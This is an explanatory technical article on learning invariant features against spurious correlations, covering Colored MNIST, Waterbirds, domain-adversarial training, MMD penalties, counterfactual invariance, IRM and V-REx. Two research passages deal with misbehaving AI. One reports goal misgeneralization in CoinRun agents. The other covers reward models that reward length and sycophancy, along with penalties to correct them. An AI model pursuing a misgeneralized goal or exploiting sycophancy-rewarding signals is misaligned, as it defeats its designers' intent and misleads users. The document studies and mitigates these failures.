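# Invariant and orthogonal feature learning against spurious correlations

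## Spurious correlations and learned representations

Invariant feature learning and orthogonal feature learning are two families of methods for training machine-learning models that stay accurate when misleading patterns in their training data disappear. Any property that correlates with the label in the training examples can help a model predict the label, even if the property has little to do with the task. Researchers call the link between such an incidental property and the label a spurious correlation. Relying on this correlation does not reduce accuracy while it holds, but on data where it is weaker or reversed, the model loses accuracy and can do worse than chance.

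*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) presents the usual example, a hypothetical training set in which most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. A neural network can reach a low training error by labeling images with green scenery as cows and images with sand as camels. It then misclassifies an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a real counterpart to the thought experiment. A commercial image-recognition service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for cows at the seaside. The paper then measures the effect with camera traps, which stay in one place and so photograph every animal against nearly the same background. A network trained on pictures from ten locations misclassified 19% of new pictures from those locations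 and 41% of pictures from nine others in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, so the error still more than doubled at new locations. Scenery explains part of the failure, and differences in lighting, camera and viewing angle probably explain some of the rest.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), selects the model with the lowest average loss over the pooled training data, where loss measures how far a prediction is from the label. Using the grass in the background lowers the average loss on cow pictures, so training puts weight on grass. The objective has no term for where a piece of information came from or whether it will still be present in later data.

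### Terms

A network of this kind has two parts. The representation, written Φ(x), is the vector of numbers that the network computes from an input x just before its last step. The classifier, w, turns that vector into a prediction, w(Φ(x)). With n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a loss ℓ, ERM solves

minimize over w and Φ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w(Φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

A core feature is a property of the input that the designer wants the prediction to rest on, such as the shape of a cow in a photograph. A spurious feature, such as the pasture behind the cow, predicts the label in the training data but may not do so when the model is used. Which features are core depends on the designer's purpose. Someone mapping land use from the same photographs would want the prediction to rest on the pasture and would treat the cow as spurious.

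Spurious correlations get into a dataset mostly through selection. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list small samples, over-represented groups and sampling noise among the causes. They also cite networks for detecting pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays instead of signs of the disease.

Methods often divide the training data into environments or groups. An environment is a labelled part of the data collected under its own conditions, such as one hospital or one year. In the cow example, the environments might be two countries, with 80% of the cows pictured in pastures in one and 90% in the other. A group is all examples that share one label value and one value of the spurious feature, such as cows on sand. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Group labels are harder to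 obtain than environment labels because someone has to know what the spurious feature is and mark its value on each example, whereas an environment label only records where or when the example was collected.

### Colored MNIST and Waterbirds

Much of the research on these methods uses two artificial test problems. Arjovsky and colleagues built one of them, Colored MNIST, from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. They coloured each image red or green according to the resulting label, but reversed the colour in 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

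The shape of the digit therefore predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every environment, while colour predicts it with 80% and 90% accuracy in the training environments and 10% in the test environment. A network trained by ERM scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. The same kind of network given only greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test environment. The label noise is essential to the design because it makes colour the better predictor during training, so a procedure that minimizes training error should prefer colour.

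Waterbirds has no such noise. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, ocean or lake for water and forest for land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the resulting group sizes:

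| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so that it has enough mismatched pictures to measure accuracy on them. ERM reached an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The average is high because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, so a model that failed on every mismatched picture would still score about 95%. The network also classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so the weakness showed up only on new pictures.

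### The two-bit model

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST to a form that allows exact calculation. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 stands for the digit and disagrees with Y with probability α. X2 stands for the colour and disagrees with Y with probability βₑ, which depends on the environment e. The two disagreements are independent given Y. Colored MNIST corresponds to α = 0.25, with βₑ equal to 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

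Under squared loss the best prediction is the average value of Y given the two bits. Pooling two training environments of equal size gives an average β of 0.15. Consider the images where X1 = +1 and X2 = −1. If Y is +1, the digit is right and the colour wrong, which has probability 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125. If Y is −1, the digit is wrong and the colour right, which has probability 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125. The prediction is then

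(0.1125 − 0.2125) / (0.1125 + 0.2125) ≈ −0.31,

which has the sign of the colour. When the two bits agree, the same calculation gives a prediction of 0.89 in their shared direction. In general the numerator is β − α, so ERM sides with colour whenever colour disagrees with the label less often than the digit does.

This predictor gets the sign wrong 90% of the time in the test environment, where its loss (half the squared error) is 0.985. Predicting zero for every image would give a loss of 0.5, and the best predictor that uses only X1 gives 0.375 in all three environments.

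### Why networks favour simple features

The calculation accounts for Colored MNIST but not for Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label, so ERM could drive its loss to zero by recognizing the bird. However, it still uses the background.

The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to learn simple rules. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues demonstrated an extreme form of this bias. They joined MNIST digits to small photographs of cars or trucks so that either half alone determined the label. The networks they trained used only the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change the prediction. Larger networks and added regularization made no difference.

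Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put the tendency into a formula. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, with a total cost of

L(p) + N · D(p).

The favoured model p minimises L(p) + N·D(p), where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that p needs compared with the true distribution. A simple rule with a few errors is favoured when N is small, and a more complicated, more accurate rule is favoured once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. On a variant of Colored MNIST, the dataset sizes at which real networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. However, more data helps only if the core feature is the more accurate predictor in training.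 In the original Colored MNIST, colour is more accurate, so ERM would still rely on it with a larger training set.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, traced failures like the one on Waterbirds to how training treats margins. An example's margin measures how far the model's output lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. Their inputs had one coordinate equal to the label, one large coordinate that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 coordinates of noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 such examples classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% on data where the large coordinate agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Gradient descent on the standard loss tends towards the smallest weights that give every example a sufficient margin. A small weight on the large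 coordinate is enough for most examples, and the model fits the exceptions by memorizing their noise.

The strength of the bias also depends on the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the standard optimizer, with Muon, a newer one, on images of digits that contain a spurious pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

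A network that relies on the background may still represent the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched pictures. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures and 94% on the same birds against a plain grey background. The network was pretrained on a large general image collection, so it may have learned much of what it knew about birds there. Even so, the result shows that a good part of the failure came from the classifier w, which gave the background too much weight, and less of it from Φ.

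### The same failure in an agent

Spurious correlations matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because training can give an agent a goal tied to the wrong feature. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by trial and error on CoinRun, an arcade-style game in which the player gets past enemies and obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In every training level, the player started at the left and the coin lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal. The reward was correct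 throughout training, so a correct reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that breaks down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes goal misgeneralization among the ways in which AI models become misaligned.

### Varying, constant and complete correlations

The kind of correlation affects how much can be learned about a spurious feature from the training data. The two-bit model distinguishes three cases by the value of β.

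A strong correlation may vary between environments, as in Colored MNIST, where β is 0.1 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. Comparing the environments then shows that colour is an unstable feature, even if no one specified it in advance. Invariant risk minimization relies on this kind of variation.

In Waterbirds, the correlation between background and label is constant but has exceptions. Splitting the training set at random would produce two environments with the same β of about 0.05, so comparing them would not distinguish the bird from the background. The 240 mismatched pictures do distinguish them, because a rule based on the background gets these pictures wrong and a rule based on the bird gets them right. The exceptions identify the bird as the core feature here because it matches the label in every picture. If label noise gave the bird more exceptions than the background, choosing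 the feature with fewer exceptions would select the background.

When the correlation is complete, β is zero and the mismatched groups are empty, because the spurious feature agrees with the label on every training example. If the core feature also fits every label, both rules have the same training error, and the formula of Marty and colleagues selects the simpler one at any N. A preference for the core feature must then come from something other than the labels, such as earlier training, an assumption about what the two features look like, or new data.

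In the original CoinRun training levels, the coin was always at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often. This remedy requires levels in which the coin is not at the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training method that does not require such levels to be identified in advance, but it must be able to train on them once it finds them. If no such level is available before deployment, the method may need different assumptions.

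## Matching feature distributions across environments

The oldest methods for learning invariant features require Φ(x) to have the same distribution in every environment. If the representations of chest X-rays have the same distribution in two hospitals, no classifier can use them to predict which hospital an X-ray came from. A mark that only one hospital puts on its images then has no effect on the diagnosis.

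These methods come from domain adaptation, the problem of training a model on labelled data from one environment (the source) for use in another (the target) where only unlabelled data is available. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, start from a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006. Without its terms for sample size, the bound is

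target error ≤ source error + divergence + J.

The divergence is large when some classifier of the kind in use can tell source examples from target examples. J is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier of that kind can reach. Training can reduce the first two terms, but J cannot be measured without the missing target labels.

### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin and colleagues reduce the divergence by training a second classifier, d, to guess the environment from Φ(x), while they train Φ to make that guess harder. Each training step has four parts:

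1. The network computes Φ(x) for a batch of examples, half from the source and half from the target.
2. The label classifier w predicts the labels of the source examples, which gives a label loss L_y. The environment classifier d predicts where each example in the batch came from, which gives an environment loss L_d.
3. Gradient descent changes w to reduce L_y and changes d to reduce L_d.
4. The parameters θ of the representation change so as to reduce L_y and increase L_d:

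θ ← θ − μ(∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ).

μ is the step size and λ is the weight on the environment loss. The minus sign in front of λ is the only difference from ordinary training of a network with two outputs. Without it, training would make the environments easier to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues implement the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer between Φ and d. This layer passes Φ(x) forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient of L_d by −1 on its way back to Φ, so standard software can run the whole procedure as gradient descent.

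At the start of training, d performs poorly and its gradient is mostly noise, so Ganin and colleagues raise λ gradually. They set λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. λ is 0 at the start, about 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through.

One can check how well the distributions match by training a new classifier to tell the environments apart and converting its error rate ε into a distance, 2(1 − 2ε). The distance is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 if it makes no mistakes. Adversarial training lowered this distance on Amazon reviews of different product types. However, features from a denoising autoencoder had a larger distance than the raw data and still improved accuracy on new product types. Ganin and colleagues note that this seems to contradict the theory. The theory gives only an upper bound on the error, so a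 model can transfer well even when the distributions differ.

### Covariance matching and maximum mean discrepancy

Other methods replace the second classifier with a formula for the difference between two sets of features. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compare covariances, which describe how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Their penalty is

L_CORAL = ‖C₁ − C₂‖² / (4k²),

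where C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices of the k features in the two environments and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. On its own the penalty has a useless solution, since a network that maps every image to the same point brings it to zero. Sun and Saenko therefore add it to the classification loss, with a weight that makes the two about equal by the end of training.

Distributions with the same covariance can still differ. A feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has variance 1, and so can a normally distributed feature, so the penalty cannot distinguish them. The penalty also ignores differences in the mean. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that the method captures only second-order statistics, but reports that it works fairly well in practice.

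Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect any difference. It uses a kernel, a function K(a, b) that measures how similar two feature vectors are, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²). Let a and a′ be independent draws of Φ(x) from one environment, and b and b′ independent draws from the other. Then

MMD² = E[K(a, a′)] + E[K(b, b′)] − 2E[K(a, b)].

The squared maximum mean discrepancy between two environments is the sum of the average similarities within each environment, minus twice the average similarity between them, where a kernel measures similarity. In *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) add it as a penalty on the last three layers of a network. They combine several kernels because each one is sensitive to different aspects of a distribution.

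With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But with K(a, b) = a · b, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the two averages. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) identifies this as the weakness of an early method that used such a kernel.

### When the label shares differ

Even a perfect match can be harmful when class proportions differ between environments. Suppose that cows are the subject of 50% of one country's animal photographs and 80% of another's, and that Φ(x) has the same distribution in both. Any classifier on top of Φ then labels the same share q of photographs "cow" in both countries. Its error rate is at least |q − 0.5| in the first country and at least |q − 0.8| in the second, because it must misclassify at least the difference between q and the true share of cows. The two error rates sum to at least 0.3, so one of them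 is at least 0.15. A perfect cow detector violates the matching condition because it labels 50% of the photographs "cow" in one country and 80% in the other.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proved this bound for demographic groups instead of countries. In general, the two error rates sum to at least the difference in label shares. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) earlier derived a looser bound from a different measure of distance between distributions. For shares of 50% and 80%, this looser bound is only about 0.04, but it also covers representations that match imperfectly.

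Zhao and colleagues also ran domain-adversarial training between collections of digit images with different label proportions. Accuracy on the target rose quickly, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source kept improving. They attributed the decline to the predicted harm from matching feature distributions. They may be right, but Ganin and colleagues saw a similar, slight decline in some of their experiments, and it became much more pronounced when they switched off the environment classifier. Ordinary overfitting to the source could therefore explain part of the decline that Zhao and colleagues saw.

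If every environment has labels, reweighting the examples is a simple way to equalize class proportions across environments. Even when the feature distributions match perfectly, however, the representation can still lead to wrong predictions.

### When the match is perfect and the features are wrong

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which both environments have the same label shares. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 have label 1. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no errors in either environment. If Φ adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both environments cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly. The feature distributions then match perfectly, but label 1 covers the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target.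 Any prediction at a given point is wrong in exactly one environment, so a classifier's two error rates sum to 1. In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, Φ reduces the divergence to zero but raises J from 0 to 1.

The two-bit model shows what this means for spurious features. The label is +1 half the time, and the colour X2 disagrees with it with probability βₑ in environment e, so

P(X2 = +1) = ½(1 − βₑ) + ½βₑ = ½.

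Colour and the digit X1 therefore each have the same distribution in every environment, however much colour's link with the label varies. A representation that keeps both bits violates the condition, because they agree in 70% of the images in one training environment and 65% in the other. The only deterministic representations that satisfy it are colour alone, the digit alone and a constant.

The training loss then selects colour, which is right 85% of the time in the pooled training data, compared with 75% for the digit. In this case, matching makes the problem worse. The best predictor based on colour alone has a loss of 1.305 in the test environment. ERM had a lower loss of 0.985 because it also used the digit and was less confident when the two bits disagreed.

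### Matching within each label value

The usual fix is to compare features within each class, so cows in one environment are compared with cows in the other, and camels with camels. This requires the distribution of Φ(x) given Y = y to be the same in every environment, for each y. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) argues for this conditional matching and calls algorithms that match whole distributions "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ.

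The new condition solves both problems above. A perfect cow detector satisfies it even when the share of cows differs between environments. In the two-bit model, the condition excludes colour, which is +1 for 90% of the positive examples in one training environment and 80% in the other. It allows the digit, which is +1 for 75% of the positive examples in both.

Matching features within each class requires labels. In domain adaptation the target environment has none, so a method has to guess them, and wrong guesses can align cows in one environment with camels in the other. Matching also works only if the spurious correlation varies between environments. It therefore cannot exclude the background when Waterbirds is split into environments at random, or a colour that agrees with the label on every example in every environment.

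Conditional matching can also discard a core feature. Suppose that on every shopping website, readers find 75% of detailed reviews and 25% of brief ones helpful. Half the reviews on one site are detailed, compared with 80% on another. Detailed reviews then make up 75% of the helpful reviews on the first site and 92% on the second. Matching within label values would exclude the level of detail, even though it predicts helpfulness the same way on both sites. Invariant risk minimization would keep it, because the same classifier is optimal on both.

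### Counterfactual invariance

In the website example, the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading the review. In the cow example, the label causes the input, because the animal determines what the photograph looks like. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that the right condition depends on the direction of causation.

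They do not compare environments. Their method needs a single dataset that records a spurious factor Z for each example, such as the tone of a review. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed had Z been z, with everything else unchanged. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that a predictor f gives the same output for every version of the text:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

Nobody observes the same review in both tones, so this definition cannot serve directly as a training objective. Veitch and colleagues instead derive statistical conditions that every predictor that meets it must satisfy in ordinary data.

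Suppose a model predicts a review's helpfulness votes from its text, where the text causes the label. Suppose also that book reviews tend to be more positive and that book buyers are quicker to click "helpful", so product type is a common cause of tone and votes. If tone does not affect the level of detail, the two are unrelated across the whole dataset, and a predictor based on detail is independent of tone, Z. But detail and tone are related among reviews with the same number of votes. A positive review is more likely to be a book review that owes some of its votes to generous readers, so it tends to be less detailed than a negative review with equal votes. A penalty applied within each vote count would therefore discourage the predictor from using detail.

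Now suppose a model predicts a film's star rating from a review, with genre as Z. Here the reviewer's opinion causes the text. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings, then words of praise are more common in reviews of romantic comedies, so a good predictor's output is associated with genre. Among reviews with the same rating, the association disappears. Requiring the output to be independent of genre across the whole dataset would remove real information about the rating, as in the example of the two countries.

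| Causal structure | What an invariant predictor satisfies |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | f(X) is independent of Z within each label value |
| The text causes the label; a common cause links Z and the label | f(X) is independent of Z overall |
| The text causes the label; the selection of examples links Z and the label | f(X) is independent of Z within each label value, provided that the link is purely spurious |

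Veitch and colleagues impose these conditions as MMD penalties, either overall or within each label value, and test them on text classifiers. In one experiment, they marked the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews so that the marks carried information about a random variable Z associated with the review score. Switching the marks afterwards changed 1.4% of predictions when the penalty was applied within label values, which is the version that fits this case. With the overall penalty, at least 2.8% changed, and strong versions of that penalty greatly reduced accuracy.

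They then swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap. When the label caused the text, the overall penalty made predictions more sensitive to it.

Satisfying the condition does not guarantee counterfactual invariance, because the condition concerns distributions and the definition concerns individual texts. A change of tone could raise the scores of some reviews and lower those of others without changing the overall distribution. Practitioners also have to identify Z, record it and know the causal direction.

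### Causal reward models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a network that scores responses. The reward model learns from pairs of responses where people have marked which one they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. If people tend to prefer longer responses, the reward model may reward length itself, and the language model learns to be long-winded.

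Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the MMD penalty to this problem. They sort responses into bins by a spurious factor such as length, and add to the usual preference loss

λ Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′),

summed over pairs of bins. The unconditional version compares all responses. The conditional version makes the comparison separately among the preferred and the rejected responses.

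They tested four biases with an 8-billion-parameter language model: sycophancy (a tendency to agree with or flatter the user), length, reliance on an irrelevant concept when judging whether a review is positive, and discrimination between demographic groups. On length, both versions did better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. The table gives some results for the other three biases.

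| Test | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: prompts where all 50 responses used the agreeing phrase | 92.67% | 62.64% | 19.78% |
| Concept bias for "price" in Yelp reviews (0 is best) | 18.88 | 6.86 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy on IMDB film reviews without the concept, average of three concepts | 74.4% | 87.9% | 60.6% |
| Discrimination score, average (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

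For the sycophancy test, Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred response with a probability of 80% and the rejected one with a probability of 20%. The phrase therefore depended on the label, and Veitch and colleagues recommend a penalty within label values in that case. This probably explains why the conditional version did so much better. A reward based only on correctness would be associated with the phrase in this dataset, so the unconditional penalty would discourage it. In the prompt template, however, the user proposes the correct answer, so the test measures how often the model repeats a stock phrase and provides little evidence about whether it would agree with a false claim.

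Neither the conditional nor the unconditional version is consistently better. The conditional version reduced bias most on the Yelp reviews but lost accuracy on the IMDB reviews, and Wang and colleagues leave explaining this to future work. Their theoretical argument supports only the unconditional version. They added the conditional version for practical reasons and did not determine which causal structure applied to each dataset.

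Both versions also need a list of the spurious factors in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this by splitting the representation into a "causal" part, which alone determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. They train a second classifier to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while a gradient reversal layer trains the representation to prevent this. Another loss term requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation, and a further penalty limits how much information the causal part carries. Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

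It is unclear why this should work for a spurious feature that predicts preferences well. Ganin and colleagues use the reversal to remove unwanted information from the features that the label classifier uses, whereas Yang and colleagues use it to remove predictive information from the features that the reward ignores. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the reversal pushes length out of the non-causal part, and the requirement to preserve information favours moving it into the causal part. Only the limit on information discourages this, and it applies to both length and quality. The reported improvements may therefore depend on length being a weaker predictor than quality in the training data.

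## Invariant risk minimization: one classifier for every environment

Matching distributions goes wrong when a good feature is more common in one environment than in another. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing how features relate to the label instead of how often they occur. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires a representation Φ on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment. If Φ meets this condition for two hospitals, each could fit its own classifier on top of Φ and arrive at the same one.

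For squared error, and for cross-entropy (the usual loss in classification), the best classifier depends only on the expected label given Φ(x). The principle then amounts to the condition that

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment,

for every value h of the representation that the environments share.

In the two-bit model, images with a digit bit of +1 have an average label of 0.5 in both training environments. Images with a colour bit of +1 have an average label of 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other. The condition therefore allows a representation that keeps only the digit bit and excludes one that keeps only the colour bit. It also excludes a representation that keeps both, because the best way to combine them depends on how reliable colour is, which differs between the environments. A representation that maps every image to the same point also satisfies the condition, so IRM must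 minimize the training loss as well.

Invariant causal prediction, an older statistical method, tests subsets of the measured variables to find those whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. This can work for a table of blood tests, but it is poorly suited to images, because a single pixel has no stable meaning and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables. IRM learns its features instead of selecting them from the measured variables.

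### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the principle with three variables, where each noise term is independent and normally distributed with mean zero:

X1 = noise of variance σ²
Y = X1 + noise of variance σ²
X2 = Y + noise of variance 1

X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is an effect of it. The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2, given one training environment with σ² = 10 and another with σ² = 20. Least-squares regression gives these coefficients:

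| Inputs | General formula | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 only | σ²/(σ² + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both: coefficient of X1 | 1/(σ² + 1) | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Both: coefficient of X2 | σ²/(σ² + 1) | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on X1 has the same coefficient in both environments. The coefficients in the other regressions change because Y varies more in the second environment while the noise in X2 stays the same, which makes X2 a relatively better measurement of Y.

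The invariant predictor is much less accurate in training. Its mean squared error is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, compared with 0.91 and 0.95 for the best predictors that use both inputs. ERM on the pooled data gives 0.06·X1 + 0.94·X2, with almost the same error as those best predictors. But if something fixes X2 at one million in a later environment, ERM predicts values of roughly 940,000, while the invariant predictor's error does not change. IRM is worth the loss of training accuracy only if such changes to X2 are a real possibility.

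Distribution matching would discard X1, since its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Invariant causal prediction also fails, because even the correct predictor has larger errors in the noisier environment.

### From the principle to IRMv1

Let Rₑ be the average loss in environment e. Written as an optimization problem, IRM is

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ),
subject to: w minimizes Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

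The problem has two levels. Checking the constraint for a single Φ would require training a classifier to completion in each environment, and Φ changes at every training step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive a single-level version, called IRMv1.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" first replaces the constraint with a penalty λ·D, where D measures how far w is from the best classifier in an environment. The squared distance between the two classifiers, a seemingly natural choice for D, would make gradient descent move away from the solution. In the worked example, take Φ(x) = (X1, c·X2) and w = (1, 0). Setting c = 0 removes X2 and gives the invariant predictor. If c is 0.01, the best classifier undoes the shrinking by giving the second feature a weight of about 91. The distance therefore grows without limit as c approaches 0, but is 0 at c = 0.

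A better measure is the slope of the loss at w, which is zero when w is optimal. For squared error and a linear classifier, this gives

D = ‖E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ]w − E[Φ(X)Y]‖².

In the example, D equals 100c² in the first environment and 400c² in the second, so it falls smoothly to zero as c does.

Training could still reduce this penalty without changing any prediction, because halving Φ and doubling w leaves w∘Φ unchanged but divides D by four. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w. They can do so because Φ can compensate for any invertible change to the classifier, and they prove that for linear models w can be the single number 1. Φ then outputs the prediction itself, and w is a dummy multiplier that training never updates.

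For other losses, they write D as a squared gradient, which gives the final objective:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The gradient shows whether multiplying every prediction by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in environment e. The penalty is zero when such a rescaling would not lower the loss in any environment.

Two environments are enough for this to work in the example. For a predictor aX1 + bX2 and squared error, the gradient is

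2b² − 2σ²[(a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b)].

It can be zero for both values of σ² only if the bracket and b are both zero, which leaves a = 0 or a = 1. Predicting zero for every input gives errors of 20 and 40, compared with 10 and 20 when predicting with X1, so minimizing the loss term selects X1.

In practice, each gradient is a noisy estimate from a small batch of examples, and squaring it would make the penalty too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients from two separate batches, which gives the right value on average.

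### What the weight λ trades off

IRMv1 is the same as ERM when λ = 0 and the environments are of equal size. Raising λ favors a predictor for which the same scaling is best in every environment, even if its loss is higher.

The two-bit model gives an idea of how large λ has to be. With half the squared error as the loss, the best predictor from the digit alone is 0.5·X1, which has a total loss of 0.75 over the two training environments and no penalty. The best predictor from colour alone is 0.7·X2, which has a total loss of 0.51, but larger predictions would reduce the loss in the first environment and smaller ones would reduce it in the second. The gradients are −0.07 and 0.07, so the penalty is 0.0098λ. Colour therefore has the lower total until λ reaches about 24. Before weighting by λ, the penalty is small even for a predictor that fails badly in the test environment, which helps explain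 why experiments use weights of 100 or more.

A large λ risks producing a classifier that predicts zero for every input, because that classifier also has zero penalty and only the loss term counts against it. The penalty is not convex, so the result can depend on where training starts. For Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues searched for a schedule that worked well, then kept λ low for the first 190 passes through the data and raised it sharply afterward.

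### Results on Colored MNIST

The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with IRMv1 had an accuracy of 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment, compared with 87.4% and 17.1% for ERM. Its test accuracy was close to the 73.0% of the network that saw only greyscale images. Its training accuracy was lower than ERM's because it gave up colour, which helped in the training environments.

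The result varies between runs. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, repeated the experiment and obtained an average test accuracy of 62.75% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 9.59 points. They also proposed another way to find the same invariant predictors. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model predicts with the average of these classifiers. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, each to lower the loss in its own environment. For many kinds of classifier, the average is an invariant predictor exactly when no environment's loss can be reduced by changing only that environment's classifier.

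On Colored MNIST, the version that trains no separate representation scored 59.9% with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so its accuracy varied less than IRMv1's but was no higher. Its reliance on colour rose and fell as training alternated between environments. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training when training accuracy was low, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve.

A more serious reservation is that the IRMv1 settings were tuned on the test set, according to Krueger and colleagues (2020) in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Someone who needs an invariant predictor normally has no data in which the spurious correlation is reversed. When Krueger and colleagues chose settings using only data from the training environments, IRMv1, ERM and their own method all scored about 52% on a benchmark version of Colored MNIST.

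### V-REx: equal losses

Krueger and colleagues replace the gradient penalty with a simpler one. Their method, V-REx, minimizes

Σₑ Rₑ + λ · Var(R₁, …, R_m),

where the variance is taken over the average losses in the m training environments. A model that relies on colour does better where colour is more reliable, so making the losses equal discourages it from using colour. This can mean doing worse on purpose in the easier environment.

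The name stands for risk extrapolation, which the two-bit model illustrates. The loss of any fixed predictor is a linear function of β, the probability that colour disagrees with the label. For 0.7·X2, the loss is 0.185 at β = 0.1 and 0.325 at β = 0.2. It rises by 0.14 for every 0.1 increase in β, reaching 1.305 at the test value of 0.9. If the losses at the two training values are equal, the line is flat and the loss is the same at 0.9. A flat line therefore protects against environments more extreme than the training ones, while minimizing the worst training loss protects only against mixtures of the training environments.

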